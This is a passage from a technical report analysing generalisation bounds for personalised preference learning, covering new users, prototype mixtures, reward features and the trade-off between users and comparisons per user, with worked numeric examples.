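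Park and colleagues assume task diversity, which here means that the seen users' weights spread evenly over all k features. They also prove a lower bound of order √(k/m), so in the worst case no method can do better for a known user, however many other users there are. For linear features, their upper bound is larger than the lower bound by a factor of about √k.

Because a developer may not want to maintain a separate model for every user, Park and colleagues also analyse a method that sorts the N users into J clusters and trains one model per cluster. Adding clusters raises the variance part of the bound, because there are more parameters to estimate, but lowers the bias part, because fewer people share a model with others unlike them. The variance part shrinks like $m^{-1/4}$ instead of $m^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as many comparisons rather than four. They attribute this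 slower rate mainly to the need for a guarantee that holds for every possible way of sorting the users.

Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, pool data for one chosen user at a time. They assume that the features are known and that users fall into an unknown number of groups with identical tastes. Their algorithm first estimates each user's weights from that user's answers alone, with a margin of error. It then links two users if their estimates, margins included, differ by less than a threshold τ, and refits the chosen user's weights on the pooled answers of that user and everyone linked to them. Up to logarithms, the reward this user loses is at most

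$$\frac{\sqrt D\,(1+\tau\sqrt H)}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\text{pool}}}},$$

where H is the number of pooled comparisons from people whose tastes in fact differ from the user's. The quantity $\lambda_{\text{pool}}$ measures how much the pooled comparisons reveal about the direction they cover least. A thousand comparisons between replies of different lengths but equal formality, for example, leave it close to zero.

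The bound from the user's own data alone is $\sqrt{D/\lambda_{\text{own}}}$. If τ is no larger than the smallest gap between two groups, H is zero and pooling can only help. A larger τ brings in more data, but some of it comes from people in other groups. With τ = 0.1 and H = 400, the numerator triples, so the pooled data must be nine times as informative as the user's own to give an equally tight bound. The algorithm links two people only if their combined margins of error are below τ, so a user with very little data has no links and gets no help from the others.

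Liu and colleagues call the person they serve a "test user", but this person already has comparisons in the dataset.

### Why a newcomer falls outside the guarantee

The theorems for seen users all treat the set of users as fixed. In the bounds of Canal and colleagues and the first theorem of Chen and colleagues, the excess risk therefore goes to zero as m grows, even if N = 3, because the learner eventually learns everything the model can represent about those three users.

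That knowledge may be useless for Dana. If none of the three users cares about formality, a distance that gives it no weight can still predict their choices well. But if Dana judges replies only by formality, no ideal point $a$ can represent her taste under that distance, because $v = -2Ma$ has no formality component for any $a$.

Park and colleagues have one theorem about a new user, who gives m comparisons of their own while the shared features stay fixed. The guarantee has almost the same form as for a seen user. The theorem assumes that the new user's reward is a weighted sum of the same k features and that the seen users' weights already cover all of them, but it doesn't treat users as draws from a population. For Dana, this means assuming that somebody in the training data cared about formality. The second theorem of Chen and colleagues replaces this assumption with a random draw of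 users.

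## The first bound for unseen users: shared prototypes and a few comparisons from each newcomer

The second theorem of Chen and colleagues assumes that Dana comes from the same population as the people who supplied the training data. She answers a few comparisons, and the learner fits her K prototype weights to those answers. The theorem bounds how much worse the resulting predictions are than an oracle's, on average. Chen and colleagues call this the first answer to the question of new users "in the context of preference alignment under the ideal point model". The claim needs that qualification because Park and colleagues had a guarantee for a new user in 2024, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, and because Chen and colleagues' proof adapts an older theorem on new tasks by Maurer and colleagues. A June 2024 preprint by Chen and colleagues described the same mixture model but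 had no theorem.

### Fitting a newcomer's weights

When Dana arrives, the learner keeps the shared parameters fixed. These are the distance matrix M and the D × K matrix Q, in which a prototype with ideal point p has the column −2Mp. For a user with prototype weights w, the squared distance to item $x_l$ minus the squared distance to item $x_r$ is

$$\Delta(w) = x_l^\top M x_l - x_r^\top M x_r + (x_l-x_r)^\top Qw.$$

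A negative value predicts that the user prefers $x_l$.

Suppose again that replies have two features, length and formality, and that squared differences in length count four times as much as squared differences in formality. Put one prototype at (1, 0) and the other at (0, 1), and let Dana's weights on them be w and 1 − w. For a reply at (1, 1) against one at (0, 0), the formula gives Δ = 3 − 6w, so Dana should pick (1, 1) if w is above 1/2. For (1, 0) against (0, 2), it gives Δ = 4 − 12w, so she should pick (1, 0) if w is above 1/3. If she picks (0, 0) in the first comparison and (1, 0) in the second, her w lies between 1/3 and 1/2, provided neither answer was a slip.

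People do slip, so the learner uses empirical risk minimisation instead of hard thresholds. Let $y_j$ be −1 if Dana picked $x_l$ in comparison j and +1 if she picked $x_r$. Then $y_j\Delta_j(w)$ is positive whenever the model predicts her choice correctly, and the fitted weights are

$$\tilde w = \arg\min_{w}\ \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell\big(y_j\,\Delta_j(w)\big).$$

The minimum is taken over the simplex, the set of all lists of K non-negative numbers that sum to one. The simplex is a line segment for two prototypes and a triangle for three.

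### The bound

The unseen-user risk $L_{\text{new}}(M,Q)$ adapts the risk that Maurer and colleagues defined for new tasks. It is the average loss on one more answer from a random user, after an analyst has fitted the weights to m answers from that user. The comparator L* is the risk of the same kind of oracle, which here has the best M and Q for the population and each newcomer's best weights:

$$L^* = \min_{M,Q}\ \mathbb E_{\text{user}}\Big[\min_{w}\ \mathbb E\,\ell\big(y\,\Delta(w)\big)\Big].$$

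Let $\hat M$ and $\hat Q$ be the matrices that the learner gets by minimising the average loss over all Nm training comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$L_{\text{new}}(\hat M,\hat Q)-L^* \;\le\; \underbrace{18\lambda\sqrt{\frac{B_M^2+K^2B_v^2}{N}}}_{\text{users term}} \;+\; \underbrace{3\lambda\sqrt{\frac{KB_v^2}{Dm}}}_{\text{adaptation term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{N}}}_{\text{confidence term}}.$$

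Here λ limits the slope of the loss, and $B_M$ and $B_v$ limit M and the columns of Q as they did for seen users. The probability is only over the random draw of the training data. $L_{\text{new}}$ already averages over users and their answers, so the theorem doesn't guarantee good predictions for any particular newcomer, such as Dana.

The formula assumes that the N seen users are drawn independently from the same population as the newcomers. It also assumes that every user, seen or new, compares pairs of items that the analyst draws independently and uniformly from the unit sphere in D dimensions, so users differ only in how they answer. The item representation must pass through a single linear map, so that a matrix M defines the distance. Most of the models that Chen and colleagues trained on text and images use a two-layer neural network instead, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem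 also requires K to be smaller than N and D, although the proof doesn't use this condition.

The loss must lie between 0 and 1. The ordinary logistic loss has no upper limit, so the analyst must cap and rescale it to use it here. A loss that falls linearly from 1 to 0 as yΔ goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat on either side, meets the condition with λ = 1.

The theorem holds even if people aren't really mixtures of K prototypes, but it assumes the learner finds the global minimum of the training loss. Canal and colleagues could guarantee this for separate ideal points and a convex loss. With prototypes, Q multiplies w and both are unknown during training, so the problem is no longer convex and gradient descent may stop above the minimum. If it stops η above, the bound grows by η.

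Setting $B_M$ = D and $B_v$ = √D, as before, and leaving out constants and the confidence term, the rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2+DK^2}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac Km}.$$

The D² term comes from the shared distance and the DK² term from the prototypes. With D = 1,000 and K = 5, the distance accounts for about 98% of their sum. N must therefore be of the same order as the number of entries in M, much as Baxter's condition required about as many users as shared parameters.

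Learning the shared distance M adds a term under the square root in the rate, which is D²/(Nm) for seen users and D²/N for newcomers. With D = 100, N = 10,000 and m = 100, the square root of this term is 0.1 for seen users and 1 for newcomers.

### Splitting the excess risk into four differences

Write $\rho_i(M,Q)$ for the lowest average loss that any weights achieve on the m answers of seen user i, and $\bar\rho(M,Q)$ for its average over the N seen users. The training loss of $\hat M$ and $\hat Q$ is exactly $\bar\rho(\hat M,\hat Q)$. Let M* and Q* be the oracle's matrices, and let $\mathbb E\rho$ be the expected value of ρ for a random user with m random answers. Then

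$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{new}}(\hat M,\hat Q)-L^* ={}& \big[L_{\text{new}}(\hat M,\hat Q)-\bar\rho(\hat M,\hat Q)\big] && \text{generalisation gap}\\
&+\big[\bar\rho(\hat M,\hat Q)-\bar\rho(M^*,Q^*)\big] && \text{training advantage}\\
&+\big[\bar\rho(M^*,Q^*)-\mathbb E\rho(M^*,Q^*)\big] && \text{luck of the sample}\\
&+\big[\mathbb E\rho(M^*,Q^*)-L^*\big] && \text{fit to noise.}
\end{aligned}$$

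As in the proof of Maurer and colleagues, the training advantage is at most zero because the learner minimised the training loss, and the fit to noise is at most zero because the fitted weights match some of the slips in the answers.

The sampling error involves only the oracle's matrices, which don't depend on the training data. Each seen user contributes one independent number between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of these numbers is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of its expectation with probability at least 1 − δ/2. This deviation bound goes into the confidence term.

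Only the generalisation gap needs real work, because $\hat M$ and $\hat Q$ do depend on the data. Chen and colleagues split it at $\mathbb E\rho$:

$$\big[L_{\text{new}}(\hat M,\hat Q)-\mathbb E\rho(\hat M,\hat Q)\big]+\big[\mathbb E\rho(\hat M,\hat Q)-\bar\rho(\hat M,\hat Q)\big].$$

One bracket is the gap between a newcomer's loss on fresh comparisons and their loss on the comparisons used to set their weights. It produces the adaptation term. The other bracket is the gap between the population and the N sampled users, and it produces the users term and the rest of the confidence term.

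In the toy population of people who like longer or shorter replies, suppose the learner knows the right feature, has unlimited seen users, and fits each user's weight to two answers. Its loss is 0.409 on fresh comparisons and 0.211 on the fitted ones, while the oracle's loss is 0.325. The generalisation gap is 0.198 and the fit to noise is −0.114, which add up to the true excess risk of 0.084. The proof replaces −0.114 with zero, so its bound would be more than twice the excess risk here even if every other part were exact.

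Chen and colleagues state the theorem with the unseen-user risk of M* and Q* as the comparator, which by their definition includes the error of fitting weights to m answers. Their proof covers the harder comparison with L*, where the oracle is given the best weights, and the weaker statement follows from it.

### Why m cancels in the users term

The gap between $\mathbb E\rho$ and $\bar\rho$ has to be small for all M and Q within the limits simultaneously. The standard tool for bounding it is Gaussian complexity, a relative of Rademacher complexity. Each seen user is assigned an independent standard normal random number $\varepsilon_i$, and the complexity is the expected maximum of $\frac1N\sum_i\varepsilon_i\,\rho_i(M,Q)$, where the maximum is taken over the allowed M and Q after the random numbers are drawn. The gap is at most √(2π) times this complexity, plus a confidence term.

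Finding that maximum directly is hard, because every $\rho_i$ contains its own minimisation over weights. Chen and colleagues instead use the Sudakov–Fernique inequality, which is related to the lemma that Maurer and colleagues used. The inequality compares two families of mean-zero Gaussian random variables, both indexed by (M, Q). If, for every two choices of (M, Q), the mean squared difference between the corresponding variables is no larger in the first family than in the second, then the expected maximum of the first family is no larger than that of the second. It is therefore enough to find a second family that satisfies this condition and is easier to maximise.

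To see how much the first family moves, change (M, Q) to (M′, Q′) and look at one user. The lowest average loss changes by at most the largest change in average loss over all weights, and the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. With the limit on the slope,

$$\big(\rho_i(M,Q)-\rho_i(M',Q')\big)^2 \;\le\; \frac{\lambda^2}{m}\ \sup_w\sum_{j=1}^m\big(\Delta_j(w)-\Delta'_j(w)\big)^2,$$

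where Δ′ is the difference in squared distances under M′ and Q′. The weights have length at most 1, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality removes them. What remains is linear in M and Q. The second family therefore has a separate random number for every answer's M part and another for each of the K prototype parts of every answer, with the whole sum multiplied by √2 λ/√m.

The largest value of the M part is on average at most $2B_M\sqrt{Nm}$ before that multiplication, and the largest value of the prototype part is at most $2KB_v\sqrt{Nm}$. Both grow like √(Nm) because each is the length of a sum of Nm terms with random signs and sizes. Putting the factors together gives

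$$\frac1N\cdot\frac{\sqrt2\,\lambda}{\sqrt m}\cdot 2\sqrt{Nm}\,\big(B_M+KB_v\big)\;\le\; 4\lambda\sqrt{\frac{B_M^2+K^2B_v^2}{N}}.$$

The √m from the number of answers cancels the √m from averaging within a user. Multiplying by √(2π) then gives a constant of about 10. The constant in the theorem is 18, so Chen and colleagues state a weaker result than their algebra supports.

As in the earlier bound for new tasks, more answers per user don't enlarge the sample of users. Suppose that, for a fixed M and Q, the best achievable loss is 0.1 for 90% of users and 0.9 for the rest. Even if we know these losses exactly for 100 random users, their average will typically differ from the population average of 0.18 by about 0.024.

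But the absence of m from the users term doesn't prove that extra comparisons are useless for learning M and Q. Maurer and colleagues justified the missing m with an environment of single-input tasks. The uniform draw of pairs excludes that environment, but the users term doesn't take this into account. If the ideal point model were exactly right, we could learn all of M from a single person who answered enough varied questions, because everybody has the same M. The D²/N term covers a harder case, in which people weigh the features differently. The best single M is then a compromise among them, and finding a good one requires a sample of many people.

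### The cost of fitting K weights

In the adaptation term, M and Q stay fixed, so only the weights w can fit the noise. The proof attaches a random sign to each of the newcomer's m answers and measures how well the best choice of w can match the signs. The M part of Δ doesn't involve w, so it averages to zero, and the D² numbers in the distance add nothing to this term.

The difference between two independent uniform points on the sphere has a mean squared length of 2, spread evenly over D directions, so each direction gets 2/D. The sum of the m signed differences, multiplied by $Q^\top$, has a mean squared length of at most $2mKB_v^2/D$. Symmetrisation, the step that introduces the signs, contributes a factor of 2, and the slope of the loss contributes λ. Taking the square root of the squared length and dividing by m then gives $2\sqrt2\,\lambda\sqrt{KB_v^2/(Dm)}$, where Chen and colleagues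 round $2\sqrt2$ up to 3.

If the newcomer had a free ideal point instead of K weights, the same calculation would give √(D/m) instead of √(K/m) with the usual sizes. For D = 100 and K = 5, prototypes cut the number of comparisons needed from each newcomer by a factor of 20. As with seen users, this saving depends on items being distributed uniformly on the sphere. If the item differences had the same mean squared length but all lay along one line, a column of Q could point along that line, and the adaptation term could be √D times larger. The users term doesn't depend on the uniform distribution, because its proof uses only the fact that items have length 1.

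The adaptation term is also looser than necessary. With K = 1 there are no weights to fit, so the term should be zero, but the formula still gives 3/√m with the usual sizes and λ = 1. The proof uses only the fact that w has length at most 1, not that its entries are non-negative and sum to one. A weighted average of K numbers never exceeds the largest of them, so no mixture can match random signs better than the best single prototype. Using this would replace 3√K with 4√(ln K), which lowers the constant from 6.7 to 5.1 for K = 5 and from 30 to 8.6 for K = 100.

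The general theorem of Maurer and colleagues seems to yield the same rate as Chen and colleagues' adaptation term, if one treats the M part of Δ as one more shared feature next to the K prototype features, although Chen and colleagues believe it doesn't directly yield their term. The theorem's term for fitting one user is then about 2.5√((2K + 4)/m). For K = 2 this is 7.1/√m, compared with 4.2/√m from the tailored proof. If so, the tailored proof improves the constant, and the √(K/m) rate comes from the uniform sphere and the small number of weights.

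### When newcomers answer fewer questions than raters

Like the theorem of Maurer and colleagues, this one assumes that a newcomer answers as many questions as each seen user did, so r = m. If r is smaller than m, the proof needs only one change. The expected fitted loss for r answers is no higher than for m, because on average weights can match fewer answers at least as closely. The adaptation term becomes $3\lambda\sqrt{KB_v^2/(Dr)}$, and the users term and the confidence term do not change. With the usual sizes, the adaptation term is below 1 only when r exceeds 9K. For K = 2, it is 0.42 at r = 100, 0.95 at r = 20 and 1.34 at r = 10.

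The bound no longer depends on m, the number of comparisons per rater. The users term and the confidence term depend on N, and the adaptation term depends on r. According to this formula, a developer whose newcomers will each answer ten questions gains nothing by asking every rater 500 questions instead of ten. That is hard to believe, since ten binary answers per person give little information about where the prototypes lie. The result comes more from m cancelling in the proof than from anything about people.

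When r is larger than m, the adaptation term splits into two parts, one of order √(K/r) and one of order √(K/m). The second part does not shrink as the newcomer answers more questions, because the training loss on m answers underestimates the true loss.

### What the constants do to the bound

Take λ = 1, $B_M$ = D, $B_v$ = √D and δ = 0.05, and a very small problem by the standards of language models, with D = 10 and K = 2. With a million seen users, and 100 comparisons from each seen user and each newcomer, the three terms are

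$$18\sqrt{\frac{100+40}{1{,}000{,}000}}\approx 0.213,\qquad 3\sqrt{\frac{2}{100}}\approx 0.424,\qquad \sqrt{\frac{8\ln 80}{1{,}000{,}000}}\approx 0.006.$$

The sum is 0.643, for a loss that can't exceed 1. Lowering the adaptation term to 0.1 would take 1,800 comparisons from every newcomer.

The number of users grows with the square of the dimension. For K = 2, it comes to the following:

| Dimension D | Seen users for a users term of 1 | The same with a constant of 10 instead of 18 | Seen users for a users term of 0.1 |
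|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45,000 | 14,000 | 4.5 million |
| 100 | 3.4 million | 1 million | 337 million |
| 1,000 | 325 million | 101 million | 32.5 billion |

At D = 1,000 the theorem's bound is vacuous unless the developer has data from about 325 million people, and reducing the users term to 0.1 would require data from several times as many people as live on Earth. Tightening the constant from 18 to 10 makes no practical difference.

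So a developer can't use this theorem to decide how many people to recruit. The rates are still useful because they separate the need for a varied enough sample of people to learn M and Q from the need for enough answers from Dana to place her among the prototypes. A single count of comparisons mixes the two. Extra answers from Dana don't correct a distance that the learner fitted to too few people. The number of answers needed from her depends on K and not on D, so using a larger language model with a wider representation needn't mean asking her more questions. These are all upper bounds, and Chen and colleagues prove no matching lower bound, so the N actually required could grow far more slowly than D².

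### Simulated newcomers

Chen and colleagues also tested the linear model on simulated users with known ideal points. The items and prototypes were random points from a normal distribution in 2 or 16 dimensions, with a minimum distance between prototypes, and a random linear map set the true distance. Each user's ideal point was exactly a prototype in one version and a mixture of prototypes in the other. Users always picked the nearer item. According to the preprint, training used the hinge loss, which is zero when the model is right by a margin of at least 1 and otherwise grows linearly without limit. The items and the loss therefore both differ from those in the theorem.

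Learning the right number of prototypes improved accuracy considerably. In two dimensions, with 100 users at three true prototypes and 100 comparisons from each user, test accuracy was 72% with one learned prototype, 84% with two and 91% with three. More comparisons per seen user also raised accuracy on new pairs from the same users. But Chen and colleagues found that learning several prototypes could do worse than learning one when each seen user gave few comparisons.

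For the newcomers, Chen and colleagues froze the linear map and the prototypes and fitted only the weights, using between 5 and 100 comparisons from each person. At about 40 comparisons, accuracy was close to that for seen users. The reported amount of training data for this result differs between the two versions of the paper. In the preprint, they list 50 seen users for the test and mention 100 comparisons from each, while in the conference version they list 50 comparisons per user and give no separate number of users.

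With D = 16, K = 5 and 50 seen users, the theorem's users term would be 65, and with 250 seen users it would still be 29. The adaptation term would be 1.06 at 40 comparisons. The model adapted well even though the bound, had it applied, would have been vacuous under these conditions.

These newcomers' preferences were easy to learn because each newcomer was a mixture of the same few prototypes as the seen users and answered every comparison reliably. Their 40 comparisons therefore gave 40 correct constraints on four free numbers. People who answer wrongly one time in ten would need more comparisons. The simulations also mainly test the adaptation term. Chen and colleagues varied the comparisons per seen user, the comparisons per newcomer and the number of prototypes, but they changed the number of seen users, N, only when they also changed the number of prototypes. They did not test how accuracy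 for newcomers depends on N alone, although N governs the largest term in the bound at realistic dimensions.

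## The 2025 variance bound: why more comparisons per user cannot replace more users

In Chen and colleagues' theorem for newcomers, m cancels out of the users term, so a developer can't use the theorem to work out how much one more comparison from a seen user would help. Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a bound that keeps m. They split the variance of the loss into a part that shrinks when each user answers more questions and a part that shrinks only when more users answer.

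The bound seems to have been added after the first preprint, which Barreto and colleagues posted on 21 March 2025. That preprint's abstract doesn't mention the bound, but the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version does. So does DeepMind's page for the paper, dated 3 December 2025, which uses the shorter title *Capturing Human Preferences with Reward Features*. The revised preprint followed on 19 February 2026. The paper uses m for the number of raters and n for the number of comparisons from each, where this report uses N and m.

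### Two variances

Take one model c, chosen before the data come in, and a loss between 0 and 1. Each user has a mean loss under this model, and the loss on single comparisons varies around that mean. The within-user variance V_w is the average, over the population, of each user's variance. The between-user variance V_b is the variance of the mean loss from user to user:

$$V_w=\mathbb E_{\text{user}}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\text{loss}\mid\text{user})\big],\qquad V_b=\operatorname{Var}_{\text{user}}\big(\mathbb E[\text{loss}\mid\text{user}]\big).$$

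In the toy population, let the model be the rule "everyone picks the longer reply", and let the loss be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The rule is wrong 10% of the time for people who like longer replies and 90% of the time for the others. The two mean losses are each 0.4 away from 0.5, so V_b = 0.4² = 0.16. For either kind of person, a single loss has variance 0.9 × 0.1, so V_w = 0.09.

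Now average the m losses of each seen user. Once we fix the user, those losses are independent, and averaging divides their variance by m. It does nothing to the user's mean. By the law of total variance, which adds the variance within groups to the variance between them, the average for a random user has variance

$$V=\frac{V_w}{m}+V_b.$$

The N user averages are independent of one another and have mean L(c). The simple bound for a single model at the start used Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the range of these averages. Barreto and colleagues' proof uses Bernstein's inequality instead, which also takes their variance into account:

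$$\Pr\big(|\hat L(c)-L(c)|>\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;2\exp\left(-\frac{N\varepsilon^2}{2V+\tfrac23\varepsilon}\right).$$

Set the right-hand side equal to δ and write g = ln(2/δ). This gives a quadratic equation, Nε² − ⅔gε − 2gV = 0, whose positive root is Proposition 1 of Barreto and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|\hat L(c)-L(c)|\;\le\;\frac{g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,gN\left(\frac{V_w}{m}+V_b\right)}}{3N}.$$

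When N is large, this is close to √(2gV/N).

V_w and V_b are population variances, so the analyst doesn't know them but can estimate them with at least two comparisons per user. To estimate V_w, the analyst averages the sample variances within users. To estimate V_b, the analyst takes the sample variance of the user averages and subtracts the estimate of V_w divided by m. For the rule "everyone picks the longer reply", both losses are 0 for Ana and Ben and 1 for Chloe, which gives estimates of 0 for V_w and 1/3 for V_b. The true values are 0.09 and 0.16. Three users are too few to estimate the variances reliably, and a bound that uses estimated variances would need an extra allowance for their error.

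### Dividing 10,000 comparisons

Let V_w = 0.10, V_b = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, and suppose the analyst can pay for 10,000 comparisons. The last row of the table removes this limit and assumes an unlimited number of comparisons from each of 100 users.

| Seen users N | Comparisons each m | Variance of a user's average | Bound on the gap | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.021 | 0.054 | 571 |
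| 1,000 | 10 | 0.030 | 0.016 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.120 | 0.0095 | 10,000 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.020 | 0.053 | 600 |

With 100 users, going from one comparison each to ten lowers the bound from 0.107 to 0.061. Another 90 comparisons per user lower it to 0.054, and infinitely many more would lower it by only another 0.001. V_w/m is smaller than V_b once m exceeds V_w/V_b, which is 5 here.

This floor is mostly real, not the result of a loose proof. Even if 100 users each answered an unlimited number of comparisons, their average loss would still differ from the population's, with a standard deviation of √(V_b/N) = 0.014. This variation arises because another 100 users would have different tastes, so a tighter inequality cannot remove it.

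Part of the bound comes from the proof method. If V_b is zero, every user has the same mean loss, and all Nm losses are independent draws around it once the users are fixed. For 100 users with 100 comparisons each, applying Hoeffding's inequality to the 10,000 losses gives a gap of at most 0.014. Proposition 1 gives 0.027, and its bound never drops below 2g/(3N), which is 0.025, however large m becomes. This is because Bernstein's inequality allows for one user's average loss falling anywhere between 0 and 1, even when a hundred answers per user make such a wide spread next to impossible.

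### The design effect

Survey statisticians deal with the same arithmetic when they sample clusters, for example by choosing villages at random and then questioning several households in each. Neighbours resemble one another, so a thousand interviews in ten villages tell the statistician less than a thousand interviews in a thousand villages. The measure of resemblance is the intraclass correlation, which the teaching page *Cluster sampling* defines as the variance between cluster means divided by the total variance. With users as the clusters,

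$$\rho=\frac{V_b}{V_b+V_w},$$

and the variance of the empirical risk becomes

$$\frac1N\left(\frac{V_w}{m}+V_b\right)=\frac{V_w+V_b}{Nm}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The first factor is what Nm independent comparisons would give. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, in the form used in the tutorial *The Design Effect*. Dividing the number of comparisons by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent comparisons that would give the same variance.

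Here ρ = 0.02/0.12 = 1/6. The design effect is 17.5 with 100 comparisons per user, 2.5 with ten, and 1 with one. At 100 per user, 10,000 comparisons from 100 users are therefore equivalent to about 571 independent ones. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches N/ρ, or 600 for 100 users. If ρ were 1, so that a user's first loss determined all the others, the limit would be N.

Extra comparisons per user help a little less in Proposition 1 than this, because its term g/(3N) depends on the number of users but not on ρ. 100 people who each answer an unlimited number of comparisons give the same bound as about 367 people who each answer one, rather than 600.

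Unlike in a survey of household income, the design effect here also depends on the model. For the rule "everyone picks the longer reply", ρ is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, so 10,000 comparisons from 100 people are worth only about 155 independent ones. For a predictor that captures each person's taste, the error rate is 10% for everybody, so V_b is zero and the same comparisons are worth the full 10,000. A useless model can also have a low V_b. One that assigns 50% to every answer has a loss of 0.693 on every comparison, so both variances are zero.

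### From one model to a class

Proposition 1 covers a model that the analyst chose in advance, whereas empirical risk minimisation chooses after seeing the data. Proposition 2 of Barreto and colleagues handles this with a covering number. Let C_α be the smallest subset that covers the class to within a tolerance of α. With ĉ the fitted model, c* the best model in the class and probability at least 1 − δ,

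$$L(\hat c)\;\le\;L(c^*)+2\inf_{\alpha}\left[\frac{g_\alpha+\sqrt{g_\alpha^2+18\,g_\alpha N\left(\frac{V_w}{m}+V_b\right)}}{3N}+2\alpha\right],\qquad g_\alpha=\ln\frac{2|C_\alpha|}{\delta}.$$

V_w/m + V_b is now the largest variance of any model in the class. The proof is the same as for a finite class, except that Bernstein's inequality replaces Hoeffding's. Moving from a model to its nearest neighbour in C_α can change the risk and the empirical risk by up to α each, which gives the 2α.

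The square root is at least g_α, so the excess-risk bound can't be smaller than

$$\frac{4\,g_\alpha}{3N}.$$

This does not depend on m, the number of comparisons per user. Unless the number of users exceeds the logarithm of the covering number by at least a third, the bound on the excess risk is above 1 and gives no information. The language model that Barreto and colleagues fine-tune has about two billion parameters. Even if each parameter in a model of that size could take only two values, the logarithm would be 1.4 billion, and the bound would stay above 1 with fewer than 1.8 billion users. Baxter's condition on N led to a similar requirement.

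The formula contains two reasons why comparisons can't replace users, and the first is more trustworthy. The V_b part reflects real differences between people. The 4g_α/(3N) part comes from allowing each user's average to range anywhere from 0 to 1, and a proof that made more use of the independent answers within each user might shrink it.

### A class with no structure

Proposition 3 gives a covering number for a class that assumes nothing about how users or items resemble each other. Such a class is a table with one free entry for each user and each item pair (in the paper, a prompt with two replies). The loss for an entry lies between 0 and 1, and fewer than 1/α evenly spaced values come within α of anything in that interval. The table therefore has a cover of at most

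$$|C_\alpha|\le\left(\frac1\alpha\right)^{(\text{number of users})\times(\text{number of pairs})}.$$

In the simulations of Barreto and colleagues, a user either likes or dislikes each of 13 text features, so there are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible users. With 1,000 item pairs and α = 0.1, the logarithm of the bound on the covering number is 8,192 × 1,000 × ln 10, or nearly 19 million. If the analyst samples 8,192 users, the limit on the excess risk is above 3,000, even though the loss can't exceed 1.

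A coarser cover doesn't help. The tolerance adds 4α to the bound, so α has to stay below 1/4, and even at 1/4 the logarithm is still 11 million. More comparisons don't help either, because the term that makes the bound so large doesn't depend on m. The bound is vacuous because it has to allow for tables like this one, where Ana's answers don't help predict Ben's, and her answer on one pair doesn't help predict her answer on the next.

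### The reward-feature model as a class

The reward-feature model adds the missing structure. A fine-tuned language model with shared parameters θ computes k features φ₁, …, φ_k of each reply, given its prompt. User i has k weights, and

$$P_i(y\succ y')=\sigma\left(\sum_{l=1}^{k}w_{il}\,\big(\varphi_l(y)-\varphi_l(y')\big)\right).$$

The features apply to every user and every reply, so Ana's answers help predict Ben's. Unlike the prototype weights of Chen and colleagues, these weights can be any real numbers, so the model can represent a user who dislikes exactly what everyone in the training data liked.

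This makes the table much smaller, but not small enough. With 32 features, 8,192 users have 262,144 weights in total, compared with more than eight million entries in the table. Even if each weight could take only two values, the logarithm of the number of models would be about 182,000, and the bound for 8,192 sampled users would still be nearly 30.

The same thing happens with a single free choice per person. If a population has U members and the class can assign each of them "longer" or "shorter" without restriction, the class contains 2^U models, and the bound on the excess risk is more than 0.92 U/N. Even if the analyst sampled as many users as the population has members, the bound would be above 0.92, which guarantees almost nothing. This makes sense, because the learner has no basis for choosing between "longer" and "shorter" for a user who was not in the sample.

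### Putting adaptation inside the model

A newcomer's own answers supply those grounds. Barreto and colleagues use them in a separate phase: they train the features together with the raters' own weights, then freeze the features and fit the newcomer's weights. Their propositions take the user as an input to the model, and say nothing about a fitting step. To apply them to newcomers, an analyst can count that step as part of the model. The input is then Dana's r answers A and the new pair, in place of her name, and the model computes the weights ŵ(A) by a logistic regression on those answers with the current features. A model in this class is

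$$c_\theta(A,y,y')=\sigma\left(\sum_{l=1}^{k}\hat w_l(A)\,\big(\varphi_l(y)-\varphi_l(y')\big)\right),$$

and only θ varies from one model to another. The size of the class no longer depends on how many people exist. Drawing a user now means drawing a person together with r of their answers, and Propositions 1 and 2 apply to people nobody has met, provided they come from the same population as the raters.

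Adaptation also changes V_b. In the toy population, if the model predicts that a new user will keep choosing the kind of reply they chose most often in their first r answers, V_w stays at 0.09. The last column gives the bound of Proposition 1 for 100 users with 100 scored comparisons each and δ = 0.05.

| What the model knows about the user | Error rate | V_b | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
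| Nothing; always predicts "longer" | 0.50 | 0.160 | 0.122 |
| One answer | 0.18 | 0.058 | 0.079 |
| Three answers | 0.12 | 0.017 | 0.051 |
| Their true taste | 0.10 | 0 | 0.027 |

Some of the V_b that remains after one or three answers comes from mistakes in those answers rather than differences in taste. Two people with the same taste can have different mean losses because one of them made a mistake in the answers that set the weights. The r answers therefore affect the bound through V_b, although r does not appear in the formula.

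The r answers used for fitting must be separate from the m answers used to measure the loss. Otherwise one user's m losses are not independent given the user and the fit, and the term V_w/m is not justified. Empirical risk minimisation over this class then means choosing the θ whose fitted weights best predict answers that the fit didn't use. Barreto and colleagues instead fit θ and the raters' weights to the same answers. This is simpler and less demanding, but it minimises a different quantity, so Proposition 2 gives no direct guarantee for the resulting model.

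### When it pays to know the user

Barreto and colleagues conclude from their analysis that an adaptive reward model should help when users disagree considerably. In Proposition 2, the guaranteed risk is the risk of the best model in the class plus an estimation term. A user-aware class therefore has the better guarantee when

$$L(c^*_{\text{blind}})-L(c^*_{\text{aware}})\;>\;\text{estimation term}_{\text{aware}}-\text{estimation term}_{\text{blind}}.$$

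Disagreement between users raises the left-hand side. More seen users shrink both estimation terms, and the difference between them with it.

A small example puts numbers on both sides. Suppose replies differ in 1,000 unrelated features and users care only about length, but the learner doesn't know which feature matters. A user-blind rule picks a feature and a direction and applies them to everyone, so there are 2,000 such rules. A user-aware rule picks a feature and uses the direction favoured by most of the user's first three answers, so there are 1,000 of these. Each of 1,000 seen users provides ten further comparisons for scoring, and a wrong prediction again has a loss of 1.

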